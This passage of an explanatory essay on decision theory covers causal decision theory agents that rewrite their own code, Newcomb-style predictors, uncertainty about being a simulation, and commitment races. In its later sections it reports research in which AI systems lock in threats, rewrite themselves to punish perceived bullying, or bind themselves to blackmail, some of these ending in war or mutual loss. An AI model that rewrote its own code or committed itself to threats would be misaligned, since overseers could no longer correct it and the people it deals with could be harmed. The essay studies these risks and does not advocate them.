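The experiment is an early demonstration, and a model whose answers favour CDT is very different from an agent that uses CDT to make decisions and rewrites its own code. The experimenters call for measurements in more realistic settings and for research on how to counteract the effect. But if training did produce a consistent CDT agent that could modify itself, Soares and Fallenstein's argument would apply to it. The agent would correct its behaviour towards predictors who read its code after its first rewrite, but not towards those who used a saved copy of the version that training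 produced.

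## When the agent may be the predictor's simulation

A CDT agent makes an exception for predictors who hold its old code because it thinks it can no longer affect their forecasts. But a predictor can forecast what a program will do by running it. Suppose the predictor copies the agent, shows the copy two boxes, and puts the million in the real opaque box if the copy takes only one. If the copy can't tell that it is a copy, an agent facing the boxes can't rule out being the copy, so its choice may determine whether the million goes in the real box.

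### Two runs of one agent

The statistician Radford Neal discussed this possibility in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) and worked it out at length in *When to take one box, when to take two*. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) reaches it by considering what a predictor would have to know. Someone could decide how many boxes to take based on whether an obscure childhood friend's name had an odd or even number of letters, so a predictor that could handle anyone would need something close to a working copy of each person. The essay describes the person and the copy as "tethered together" by common interests.

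Some people object that this is no longer CDT, because the agent's choice seems to change a forecast that already exists. In the comments on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post that makes the same proposal, Neal replied that no causation runs backwards in time. The copy chooses, the predictor fills the boxes, and then the real agent chooses. The agent doesn't know which of the two choices it is making. Neal compares it to someone who knows they descend from a famous person, but not whether they are the grandchild or the great-grandchild. CDT can handle this uncertainty as it handles any other, by averaging over the possibilities.

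The proposal also differs from Spohn's, in which one early decision influences both the forecast and the act. Here the agent influences the forecast if it is the simulation and the real boxes if it is not, but never both.

### How likely the simulation has to be

Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that it cares about the real agent's money in either case. The real agent's winnings are:

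| | Agent is real, box full | Agent is real, box empty | Agent is simulated, real agent takes one box | Agent is simulated, real agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The dominance argument for two-boxing fails, because two-boxing is worse in the last two columns. CDT weighs the columns by their probabilities and recommends one-boxing if

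sM > (1 − s)K

This holds when s is above K/(M + K), which is just under 0.1%. For example, an agent that thought it equally likely to be real or simulated would value one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing.

That is half of $999,000, the difference between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Neal explains that two instances of the agent face the choice, and each counts only what its own choice causes. If both take one box instead of two, the real agent gains the full $999,000.

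### Splitting credence between the runs

Newcomb's problem doesn't specify the value of s. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer show why the value is controversial, using a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the box at random. The agent therefore faces the boxes once after heads and twice after tails.

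On one view, called halfing, the agent learns nothing about the coin from facing the boxes, since it would have faced them either way. The probability of tails stays at one half, and the agent splits it equally between the real and simulated runs, so s is ¼. On the other view, called thirding, the agent weights each kind of run by how often it occurs on average. The real run after heads, the real run after tails and the simulated run after tails are equally common, so s is ⅓.

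Either figure is far above 0.1%, so CDT recommends one-boxing, by $249,250 or by about $332,667. The two rules lead to different choices only when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. If the predictor runs the agent with probability 2p − 1 and otherwise decides at random whether to fill the box, its accuracy is p. CDT with thirding takes one box if p is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for a free rewrite before the prediction. With halfing, the threshold is about 0.501. If p were 0.5007, a halfer would take both boxes even though it would have paid in advance to be a one-boxer.

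Thirding also reproduces the value of the rewrite. If p is 0.99, s is 0.98/1.98, or about 49.5%, and one-boxing is worth about $494,444 more than two-boxing in each run. The predictor's method produces 1.98 runs on average, and multiplying that by the gain per run gives $979,000.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies thirding combined with CDT, and a form of halfing combined with evidential decision theory. An evidential agent already treats its choice as a sign of what all its runs will do. If it also gave extra weight to possibilities with more runs, it would count those runs twice.

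### What Cooper and colleagues prove

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the method works for every Newcomb-like problem. It works for a problem if some reasonable belief about which instance the agent is would lead CDT to choose the policy that is best in advance. They use "best in advance" in an evidential sense, ranking policies by how well an agent with each policy can expect to do, regardless of when the prediction was made. One-boxing therefore counts as best even against the predictor that relies on the agent's DNA.

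Cooper and colleagues describe a problem by a dependence function, which gives the other party's behaviour for every policy the agent might have, including randomised ones. Piccione and Rubinstein showed in 1997 that CDT with thirding can support the best policy when all other parties are exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to parties that only resemble the agent.

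In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can keep quiet or testify against the other. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug that stops her from remembering the first occasion, and she counts as keeping quiet only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both keep quiet, 5 if only she testifies, 2 if both testify and 0 if only Theodora does. Dorothea believes that if she keeps quiet with probability x, Theodora will keep quiet on each occasion with probability

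F(x) = 1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³

No one is actually being simulated, but Theodora behaves exactly as if, on each occasion, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and then, five times in six, did what the majority of them did. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is simulated.

CDT compares acts in one run while holding the agent's behaviour in the other runs fixed. Cooper and colleagues therefore look for policies that are ratifiable, meaning that an agent that expects to follow the policy has no reason to depart from it. Dorothea has three:

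- Keep quiet with probability of about 0.88, for an expected payoff of about 2.19
- Always testify, for about 2.08
- Keep quiet with probability of about 0.36, for about 1.68

The 0.88 policy is the best in advance. The 0.36 policy is the worst one available to her, yet if she expected to follow it, she would see nothing to gain from changing her choice in a single run.

The general theorem is that when a finite number of simulations can reproduce the dependence function, the policy that is best in advance is ratifiable for CDT with thirding. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to every dependence function that is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, using simulations that reproduce only the effect of small changes to the policy. Their final version, Generalised Generalised Thirding, uses no simulations. It weights the agent's credence in being each party by how strongly that party's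 behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy.

All these methods support the same policies, those where no small shift towards any single act would, to first order, raise the payoff expected in advance. The best policy always passes this test, but so can a local maximum that isn't the best overall, or even a local minimum.

This makes the final version hard to accept as a rule for s. A belief about where one is ordinarily depends on evidence about one's location, but here the credence depends on how steeply someone else's behaviour varies with one's own, and many different sets of weights work equally well. Cooper and colleagues want beliefs that justify good policies, not just a method that produces such policies. Their case is persuasive when a predictor actually runs copies of the agent, but much weaker when the copies are a way of rewriting a formula.

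### Where CDT can still go wrong

Newcomb's problem itself can have a bad ratifiable policy. Neal considers a predictor that runs the agent three times and follows the majority. The agent has one chance in four of being real, and if it is simulated, its choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree. If every run takes one box with probability x, the advantage of one-boxing is

¾ × 2x(1 − x) × M − ¼ × K

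Neal uses this to show that the best policy is to randomise slightly, taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983. This is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. But an agent that is sure all its runs will take both boxes sets x at zero in the formula, and so calculates that one-boxing is $250 worse. Every run then takes both boxes, and the real agent leaves with $1,000. This can't happen with a single simulation, because one run's choice always determines whether the box is full.

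Other problems have no good solution. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the dependence function can jump, there is a problem in which CDT cannot support the best policy under any beliefs that meet two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and regard its act as making that copy more likely to act the same way. Second, it must give no credence to situations that could not arise. A familiar example of a jump comes from Nozick's rule about random choices, under which the box is full for an agent certain to take one box and empty for an agent that leaves even a small part of the choice to chance.

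The theorems also assume that the runs randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary, and that an agent unable to randomise may have no ratifiable policy.

### Accepting the protective rewrite

In Retro Blackmail, a researcher uses an agent's original code to predict whether it will accept a rewrite that stops it from paying. In Soares and Fallenstein's analysis, the CDT agent reasons that the researcher is examining a separate instance of it, whose choice it does not control. The agent can be sure of this only if it knows that it is not that instance. If the researcher makes the prediction by running the code, the agent considering the rewrite may be the instance running on the researcher's computer.

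Suppose the agent expects that if it is real, the researcher will certainly release the virus, and that if it is simulated, the real agent will not have rewritten itself.

- If the agent is simulated, accepting the rewrite makes the researcher withhold the virus and saves the real agent $100 million.
- If the agent is real, accepting the rewrite costs it $50 million, as before.

The agent accepts if s × $100 million is greater than (1 − s) × $50 million, which holds when s is above one third. These figures are also illustrative. With one simulation and one real agent, s would be one half, and accepting would be worth $25 million on average.

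An agent that thinks the other instance might accept the rewrite needs a smaller s to accept it too. Let a be its credence that the other instance accepts. The expected saving if the agent is simulated rises to $100 million + a × $50 million, because a real agent that had accepted would lose more to a virus. The expected cost if it is real falls to (1 − a) × $50 million. If s is ¼, the agent accepts when a is above ¼ and declines when a is below it, so expecting to accept and expecting to decline can each be self-fulfilling. If s is above one third, the agent accepts whatever the value of a.

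Doubt about being simulated can therefore lead the agent to one-box against a predictor that read its code before the rewrite, which an early rewrite could not do. Son of CDT otherwise two-boxes against every predictor that read the agent before 7 a.m. But suppose a predictor has the agent's code from 6 a.m. and simulates the agent through the rewrite. The agent choosing its new program at 7 may be in that simulation, and its choice may determine whether the box is full. If s is above 0.1%, it would install one-boxing against this predictor and keep two-boxing only against early readers that use some other method.

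The same doubt removes much of the agent's reason to rewrite itself. Becoming a one-boxer on Sunday was worth $979,000 because the agent expected to take both boxes on Saturday. If the possibility of being simulated will lead it to take one box on Saturday anyway, rewriting itself gains it nothing.

Treutlein (2017) says in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that this kind of doubt makes decision theories "more updateless", since the agent reasons without knowing its position in the problem. For example, in counterfactual mugging, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that the predictor simulates the agent only if the coin lands heads. An agent asked for $100 is then equally likely to be a simulation after heads or the real agent after tails. If the prize is $10,000, paying therefore has an expected value of $4,950, the same as a policy of paying had before the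 toss.

### Predictors that do not run the agent

A predictor may use statistics instead of a simulation. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, their diet and the books they have read. A predictor with the library's records or everyone's bowling scores might be right 80% of the time. Since this predictor doesn't simulate anyone, a resident has no reason to wonder whether he is a simulation, and CDT still tells him to take both boxes.

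Neal thinks that predicting people with 99.99% accuracy would require simulating them, because a choice can depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues more generally that an agent could make itself unpredictable by using any internal process the predictor failed to reproduce. But this argument is about what it would take to predict every possible agent. A researcher who can prove from a program's code that it always takes both boxes doesn't need to run it to predict its choice, and an agent with a simple decision procedure can't infer from the predictor's record that anyone is simulating it.

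The agent may not know which method the predictor uses. If it thinks there is a chance b that the predictor will run it once, thirding gives s = b/(1 + b). The required b is only 0.1% for the boxes, but more than one half for the protective rewrite under the pessimistic assumptions above.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if nobody runs a simulation. They reason that anything sure to act as the agent does is in effect a copy of it. Neal would not go this far. He assumes that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. He thinks that if it were not, people would know from their own consciousness that they were not simulations, and should treat the predictor like one that uses statistics.

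### Whether the agent could tell

An agent that could recognise a simulation would take one box inside it and both boxes outside, and leave with $1,001,000. The predictor therefore needs a simulation that the agent can't recognise. For people, this would mean copying a brain and a room in fine detail, which is far beyond present technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. Neal notes that software is different. A predictor could copy an AI agent exactly and run the copy on a faster computer, in the same artificial surroundings. If the program receives the same inputs in both runs, it has to make the same choice.

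Even an irrelevant difference can make the argument fail. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. Each can see which twin she is, so both defect under CDT, although the shoes have nothing to do with how they reason. They respond by allowing an agent to give credence to being someone whose observations differ from its own. This restores cooperation, but a twin who sees that her shoes are red has excellent evidence that she isn't the twin in blue shoes.

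### Caring about the other run

If a simulation cares only about what happens to itself, the contents of the real boxes don't matter to it. The agent should then decide as though it were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulation thinks almost exactly as the real person does and is never sure that it isn't that person. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that a simulation might not care what the real agent receives, but adds that designers would want to build an agent that does care. A machine whose goal is to increase the balance of a particular bank account would care automatically, since its simulated and real runs would share that goal.

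Even slight concern for the real agent can lead a simulated agent to take one box. If s is one half, it does so as long as it values a dollar for the real agent more than a thousandth as much as a dollar it would get if it were real. To accept the protective rewrite under the same pessimistic assumptions, it would have to value the real agent's dollar more than half as much as its own.

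## Rewriting oneself for problems not yet known

The case for rewriting on Sunday assumed that the agent already knew about the boxes. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, nobody warns the agent. By the time it hears of the predictor on Saturday, it is too late for a rewrite to help, unless the agent suspects that it is a simulation.

Gloria always makes the choice that has the best results for the agents who make it, so she doesn't need to know about a problem in advance. Yudkowsky points out that she does better than even a resolute CDT agent when both learn which problem they face only after the predictor has acted. A CDT agent can match her only by rewriting itself before it knows which problems it will face.

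### A bet on which problems will come

On Sunday the agent needs only some credence that people will read it and later treat it according to what they find. The value of installing a program R is then

V(R) = Σ P(i) × G(i) − c

where i ranges over the problems the agent thinks it might face, P(i) is the chance of facing problem i with a reading after the rewrite, G(i) is how much better R would do there than CDT, and c is the cost of rewriting. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of being stranded in Parfit's desert, where becoming trustworthy was worth $710, adds $7.10 to the sum.

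An agent that makes an exception only for Newcomb's boxes would still be left in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A general rule, such as Reena's resolution to do whatever Gloria would do, also covers problems that nobody has described yet. The agent does best to adopt such a rule early, because it can't tell which readings of it will matter if it doesn't know what problems are coming.

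But G(i) can be negative. A program that does well with one predictor may do badly with another, so whether a general rewrite helps depends on which problems the agent turns out to face.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz makes this point with a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes and options are the same as in Newcomb's original problem, but the demon has predicted what the agent would do in the original. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if it predicted only one.

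Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge, including Gloria, because the demon has not tried to predict that choice. If the predictor and the demon never err, the payoffs are:

| What the agent would do in the original | Payoff in the original | Payoff in the Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | M = $1,000,000 | K = $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | K = $1,000 | M + K = $1,001,000 |

A reader asked Schwarz whether an agent could bind itself to take one box in the original problem and both in the Revenge. It could, but the first row already covers that policy. The demon rewards people for what they would do in the original, so no policy can collect the million in both problems.

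Let a be the chance that the agent will face the original and b the chance that it will face the Revenge, with a reading after the rewrite in each case. The one-boxing disposition is better if

a(M − K) > bM

With the usual prizes, the one-boxing disposition is better only if the original is more than about 1.001 times as likely as the Revenge. If each has a 1% chance, the two-boxing disposition is better by $10. If the original has a 2% chance and the Revenge 1%, the one-boxing disposition is better by $9,980.

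The choice also depends on how accurate the predictor and the demon are. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the demon only 60%, one-boxing gains $979,000 in the original and loses $200,000 in the Revenge. The agent should then become a one-boxer even if the Revenge is four times as likely as the original.

Schwarz considers the two problems equally far-fetched and says we can't tell which is more likely without knowing more about the world. An agent that thought them equally likely, and expected the readers in both to be equally accurate, would have no reason to become a one-boxer. It might still rewrite itself to do better in other problems, such as the one in the desert.

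### The Alphabetical Box

The agent's calculation includes unfair problems along with fair ones, so the natural objection that the Revenge is unfair makes no difference to it. The objection does matter to anyone who wants to judge a decision theory by how well its followers do, since losing a rigged game is weak evidence about the loser's reasoning.

Yudkowsky explains what he means by a rigged game with a problem called the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers a parent box A, containing $1,000, and box B, containing $2,000. It will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent chooses by picking whichever label comes first in the alphabet. The superintelligence is watching the parent's thoughts, so picking A in order to save her is not enough.

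A human parent might be unable to take the alphabetically first box without considering the consequences. A machine that could edit its own code would add an exception telling it to do so during the hour in which it expected to face the boxes. Yudkowsky thinks the machine should do this, and that its reason for doing so is no criticism of maximising expected utility. The superintelligence rewards one way of thinking, and someone could set up a similar reward for any other.

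Causal theorists have made the same complaint about Newcomb's predictor, accusing it of rewarding irrationality. Yudkowsky replies by imagining a predictor that really is prejudiced and leaves the box empty for followers of some theory, whatever they would choose. Everyone who meets this predictor takes both boxes, since nobody can gain by leaving one behind. Newcomb's predictor fills the box based only on the choice it predicts, so someone who takes one box out of superstition gets the same million as someone who takes it after long reflection.

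He therefore counts decision-determined problems as fair, since their payoffs depend on the agent's decisions and nothing else about the agent. This has to be true of how the problem works, and past results can be misleading. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month, but everyone who took B happened to have a gene that made it worse for them. People without the gene would have been ill for only a day after taking B. The record makes the outcome seem to depend only on the choice of vaccine, but someone who knows that they lack the gene would be foolish to choose A.

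### Whether the Revenge is fair

Schwarz sees no difference in fairness between Newcomb's original problem and the Revenge. The predictor in the original in effect gives a million dollars to people it believes are disposed to take one box, while the demon in the Revenge gives a million to people it believes are disposed to take both.

Yudkowsky's definition does separate the two cases. It allows the set-up to refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point in the problem. The demon looks at a decision in Newcomb's original problem, which the agent may never face, so the Revenge is not fair by this definition.

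The same condition excludes some cases that Yudkowsky wants to use against CDT. If the driver leaves the traveller in the desert, the traveller never has to decide whether to pay. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it. Yudkowsky says that the hitchhiker case only approximates his definition, but he gives a different reason. He says that how readily people blush may depend on how they reason, as well as on what they will do.

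Yudkowsky and Soares later used a looser wording that includes these cases again. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, quotes them as requiring that the outcome depend only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand". Under this wording, the traveller's payment counts even if he never gets home. The Revenge is still excluded, because the demon considers behaviour in a different dilemma.

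But the boundary between one dilemma and the next is not obvious. Suppose the same people face the Revenge in the morning and the original in the afternoon. If we treat the whole day as one dilemma, it is fair by either wording. With perfect detection, people who take one box in the afternoon finish the day with $1,001,000, and people who take both finish with $1,002,000. Gloria would take both if she understood the arrangement, so she would do as well as anyone. She loses out in the Revenge only if she doesn't know about it when she decides how to act in the original, or if the original never happens.

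Schwarz adds that causal theorists can call the original Newcomb's problem unfair, since the payoff depends on a box's contents, which the agent doesn't control. He doubts there is any neutral standard of fairness by which functional decision theory always does best.

Online critics have also devised problems in which the payoff depends only on the choice, yet a particular theory does badly. In one, a predictor simulates a follower of the theory and hides a prize in whichever of ten boxes the simulated agent was least likely to take. Followers of the theory have at most a 10% chance of winning, while other people can run the same simulation and find the prize. One reply is that these people win only because they can do more computation, so their theory need not be better. Still, the example suggests that a definition based on choices alone allows problems designed to defeat any given theory.

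Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should give an agent meant to do as well as possible over its lifetime. A CDT agent considering a general rewrite is in much the same position as the engineer. If it expected to meet someone who punished one-boxers, it would have to take that into account, however unfair the punishment.

### How often people face problems like the original

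A reader of Schwarz's post argued that the original Newcomb problem is much more common than the Revenge. Demons are rare, but people offer each other trust and power all the time, based on how they judge each other's character. The reader cited Soares, who argued in 2014 that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere.

Soares argues that people constantly reveal how they make decisions through facial expressions, posture and tone of voice, which they can't fully control. Others form impressions from these signs and use them to decide whom to hire, live with or do business with. These impressions are often wrong, but the argument requires only that they be somewhat better than chance.

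He gives the example of a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident will get the job, worth $100,000, whether they act boldly or timidly. One who comes across as shy won't get the job, and will be laughed at if they act boldly, which is as bad as losing $10. During the interview, acting timidly is never worse and may save the $10. But candidates who know they will act timidly come across as shy, so they don't get the job. A candidate who could commit beforehand to acting boldly would gain $100,000.

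The argument works only if changing the candidate's disposition would change the impression they make. In the online discussion, one critic suggested that candidates might be both shy and timid because they are afraid of being laughed at. Resolving to be bold would not remove this fear, so the candidate would still seem shy and lose $10. The case would then resemble the one in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Soares accepted the general point and added that it must be true that the person would have given different signals if they had been going to act differently.

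It also assumes that people judge others by more than reputation. If the driver in the desert looks up the traveller's record online, the traveller already has a causal reason to pay, since paying will help him get his next lift. Yudkowsky agrees that CDT can handle cases in which only past acts matter. He thinks such cases are rare, because the traveller's stutter or faint blush can also influence the driver. He likes to imagine the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades learning to read tiny movements of the face.

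Yudkowsky argues that CDT miscalculates if an agent's disposition has even a 0.0001 influence on how others treat it. But an influence that small often won't change what the agent should do. If becoming a one-boxer raised the chance of a full box by 0.0001, the change would be worth $100 and cost $1,000, so the agent should stay as it was. Yudkowsky's point matters more when the agent is choosing an amount, such as how much to invest, because a small error in the calculation can then change the answer slightly.

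Schwarz replied to the reader that the argument may depend on treating people as if they wanted only money or comfort. Real people also care about each other, their integrity and punishing unfair offers. A traveller who minded breaking his word more than losing $100 would pay the driver under CDT.

In his review of functional decision theory, Schwarz says that if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. He describes twins who each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A twin who cares equally about both sentences never does worse by staying silent, and does much better if her twin is silent too. This agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises. He allows that purely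 selfish agents might do better in our world with functional decision theory.

A CDT agent could use this approach on itself. If the traveller made himself care about keeping promises, he would gain the same $710 as by changing how he decides. He would also be trustworthy in situations he had not foreseen, but he would still take both boxes unless he had promised to take one.

Anyone estimating how common the original problem is should also consider everyday versions of the Revenge, which need no demon. For example, a gang that wants someone to betray a rival might prefer a recruit who would not pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Most people probably meet more employers and friends who value honesty than gangs who value treachery, so becoming trustworthy looks like a good bet for them. This is weaker evidence for one-boxing with strange predictors, because their motives are much harder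 to guess.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent can't include in its calculation a problem it has never thought of. If a CDT agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. without having thought of the Revenge, it gives the Revenge no weight. Son of CDT will also give it no weight, because it keeps the credences the agent had at 7 a.m.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this difficulty in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They consider agents that follow the policy that looked best from some starting point, whatever they have observed since. A closed-minded agent of this kind ignores possibilities that occur to it later. An open-minded one works out the probabilities it should have assigned at the start if it had been aware of everything it can now conceive of. It then switches to the policy that is best by those probabilities, among the policies that fit what it has already done.

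Only some discoveries give an open-minded agent reason to change its policy. In counterfactual mugging, the agent will still pay after learning how the coin landed, because it had already considered both results when it chose its policy. But it may change its mind if it realises for the first time that someone might reward people for refusing to pay.

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first and can predict Alice perfectly. It will swerve if Alice would dare whatever it does, and dare if she would swerve in response. Alice therefore adopts the policy of always daring and expects to get 0.

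The predictor dares. Alice now realises that some predictors may be crazy, meaning that they dare whatever she would do. Let x be the probability she now thinks she should have assigned at the start to the predictor being crazy.

- Always dare: −10x
- Swerve if the predictor dares: −1

Swerving is better if x is above 10%. If x is 50%, for example, always daring is worth −5. If x is only 5%, always daring is worth −0.5, so an open-minded Alice keeps to her policy and crashes. She does so even though the predictor in front of her must be crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her daring and swerved. She revises her starting probabilities to include the new possibility, but does not update them on the predictor's move.

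Open-mindedness also lets others manipulate Alice. If x is 50%, a normal predictor can foresee that daring will make her think of crazy predictors and then swerve. It therefore dares, and she gets −1. A closed-minded Alice would have got 0 from the same predictor.

The same thing could happen with the boxes. Suppose an agent has become a one-boxer because it gave Newcomb's original problem a 1% chance. It later hears of the Revenge and decides it should have given that problem a 2% chance. If detection is perfect, its revised calculation favours two-boxing by $10,010, so it switches. Anyone who wanted to avoid paying the million in the original problem could mention the demon to the agent before the predictor made its forecast.

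Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised probabilities. They consider a compromise in which the agent is open-minded except where that would make it exploitable. In the game of Chicken, Alice would then always dare, and her expected payoff when x is 50% would be −5 instead of −1. They prefer to accept some exploitation.

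It is also unclear how Alice should choose x. One proposal, called reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same when the agent thinks of a new one. This doesn't directly limit the new one's probability. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, examine whether conservative rules of this kind can be extended to new possibilities. Macé and colleagues cite their work for the objection that thinking of a new possibility can be relevant to the relative probabilities of the old ones. For example, someone who realises that a demon might be interested in how people choose between boxes might also come to think Newcomb's problem more likely, compared with being stranded in a desert.

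A CDT agent rewriting itself at 7 a.m. would have to decide how open-minded to make its new program. A completely closed-minded program could leave the agent without instructions, for example if it later discovered a rule that made the planned act impossible. But Macé and colleagues suggest several reasons an agent might want to close its mind. Doing so would save computation and keep the agent from being led to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Other agents may also find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it more effective as a commitment.

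## When other agents can also commit themselves

Newcomb's predictor examines the agent but wants nothing from it. Most of the people and programs an agent meets have aims of their own, and some can also commit themselves. They may have irreversibly committed to a policy before they read the agent's new program.

### Binding that the other player can see

McClennen's two-player game, in which one player gains by binding itself not to exploit the other's generosity, has these payoffs, with Row's first:

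| | Column holds back | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row is generous | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column moves second, and if Column doesn't bind itself, Row plays safe and each gets 2. Binding itself helps Column only if Row knows about it. Newcomb's predictor can detect a private resolution, but Row may not be able to.

Let v be the chance that Row learns of the binding before moving, and suppose Row plays safe if it doesn't. A bound Column then expects 3v + (1 − v), or 1 + 2v, compared with 2 for an unbound one. Binding is worthwhile only if v is above 50%, or above 60% if binding lowers Column's payoff by 0.2.

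In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggests that Column would do better to commit to holding back only if Row is generous. If Row doesn't notice the commitment and plays safe, Column exploits as before and still gets 2. Column's expected payoff is then 2 + v, so a free commitment is worth making if there is any chance that Row will notice it.

### Chicken between agents that can rewrite themselves

Column's binding also benefits Row. In the game of Chicken, one driver's binding benefits it at the other's expense. Suppose each driver's own payoffs are:

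| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Dare | 1 | −10 |

If Ada rewrites herself to dare whatever happens, and Ben reads her new program while he is still an ordinary CDT agent, he will swerve, because swerving gets him −1 and daring gets him −10. Ada then gets 1. Rewriting himself to dare would now leave Ben 9 worse off.

If neither could rewrite itself or tell what the other would do, the game would be in equilibrium if each dared 10% of the time. Each would then expect a payoff of −0.1, whether it dared or swerved. Ada therefore gains 1.1 by being the first to be recognized as committed.

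Ben can do the same calculation. Suppose Ada and Ben must each decide today whether to rewrite their own program, and neither can read the other's program until tomorrow. Let c be Ada's credence that Ben will rewrite his program today.

- Rewrite: 1 × (1 − c) − 10 × c = 1 − 11c
- No rewrite: −0.1 × (1 − c) − 1 × c = −0.1 − 0.9c

Rewriting is better for Ada if c, the chance she gives to Ben rewriting himself too, is below about 10.9%. If she is wrong about Ben, both may commit themselves and crash. Even if each correctly expects the other to rewrite itself 10.9% of the time, both do worse than if neither could rewrite itself. Each one's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2, and the chance of a crash rises from 1% to about 2%.

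Ada might try a less rigid program, which dares unless it finds that Ben has bound himself to dare. But if Ben expects her to give way, he has a reason to bind himself. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, discusses the same difficulty in *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, published in April 2026. In its example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each learns of the other's demand only after a delay. Both may lock in the demand, and neither wants to make its own demand revocable, for fear that the other will exploit this.

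### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) describes a general version of this in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care whether someone's past bad behaviour produced the options they now face. CDT agents that care only about money are an example. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, and it makes threats if it expects others to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit itself before the others do, even if it has not yet learned or thought much.

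The advice to rewrite oneself as early as possible therefore has a drawback when other agents can also commit themselves. An agent that makes a general rewrite takes on many commitments at once, including some towards agents it knows nothing about and may not have imagined.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet years later, they go to war because they disagree about what counts as bullying.

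Suppose the AIs must divide $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first $66.67 and the second $33.33, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If each has adopted the standard that favours it, their demands total $116.67, and each sees the other as the bully.

One objection is that sensible agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to choose well. Both would do better if they both waited, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other.

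People rarely make devastating threats, partly because they worry about their reputations and find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo expects both restraints to be weaker for machines that can alter their own code. He does not claim that disaster is likely, and he does not estimate how often agents would commit too early. He once resolved to follow an updateless decision theory and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

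### Blackmailers that bind themselves

In the ordinary blackmail cases, a policy of refusing to pay protects an agent because the researcher releases the virus only after forecasting payment. A blackmailer that can rewrite itself could drop this condition and release the virus whatever it forecasts. With the same sums as before, in millions of dollars and with the agent's payoff first, the results are:

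| | Blackmailer releases the virus only if it forecasts payment | Blackmailer releases the virus whatever it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses to pay | 0, 0 | −150, −150 |
| Agent pays | −100, 100 | −100, 100 |

The blackmailer gains nothing by binding itself if the agent's policy is already fixed, and it loses $150 million if that policy is to refuse. The blackmailer gains only if the agent learns of the binding while still free to choose. The agent will then pay, because refusing would cost it another $50 million.

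Suppose the two sides must choose without seeing each other's choice. Let b be the probability the agent assigns to the blackmailer having bound itself. Refusing costs the agent b × $150 million on average and paying costs $100 million, so it should refuse if b is below two-thirds. Suppose also that the blackmailer expects an agent that is not yet bound to pay if it sees that the blackmailer is bound, and to commit to refusing if it sees that the blackmailer is not. The blackmailer should then bind itself if it thinks the chance that the agent is already bound to refuse is below 40%. If the agent's estimate is 50% and the blackmailer's is 30%, both will bind themselves and each will lose $150 million.

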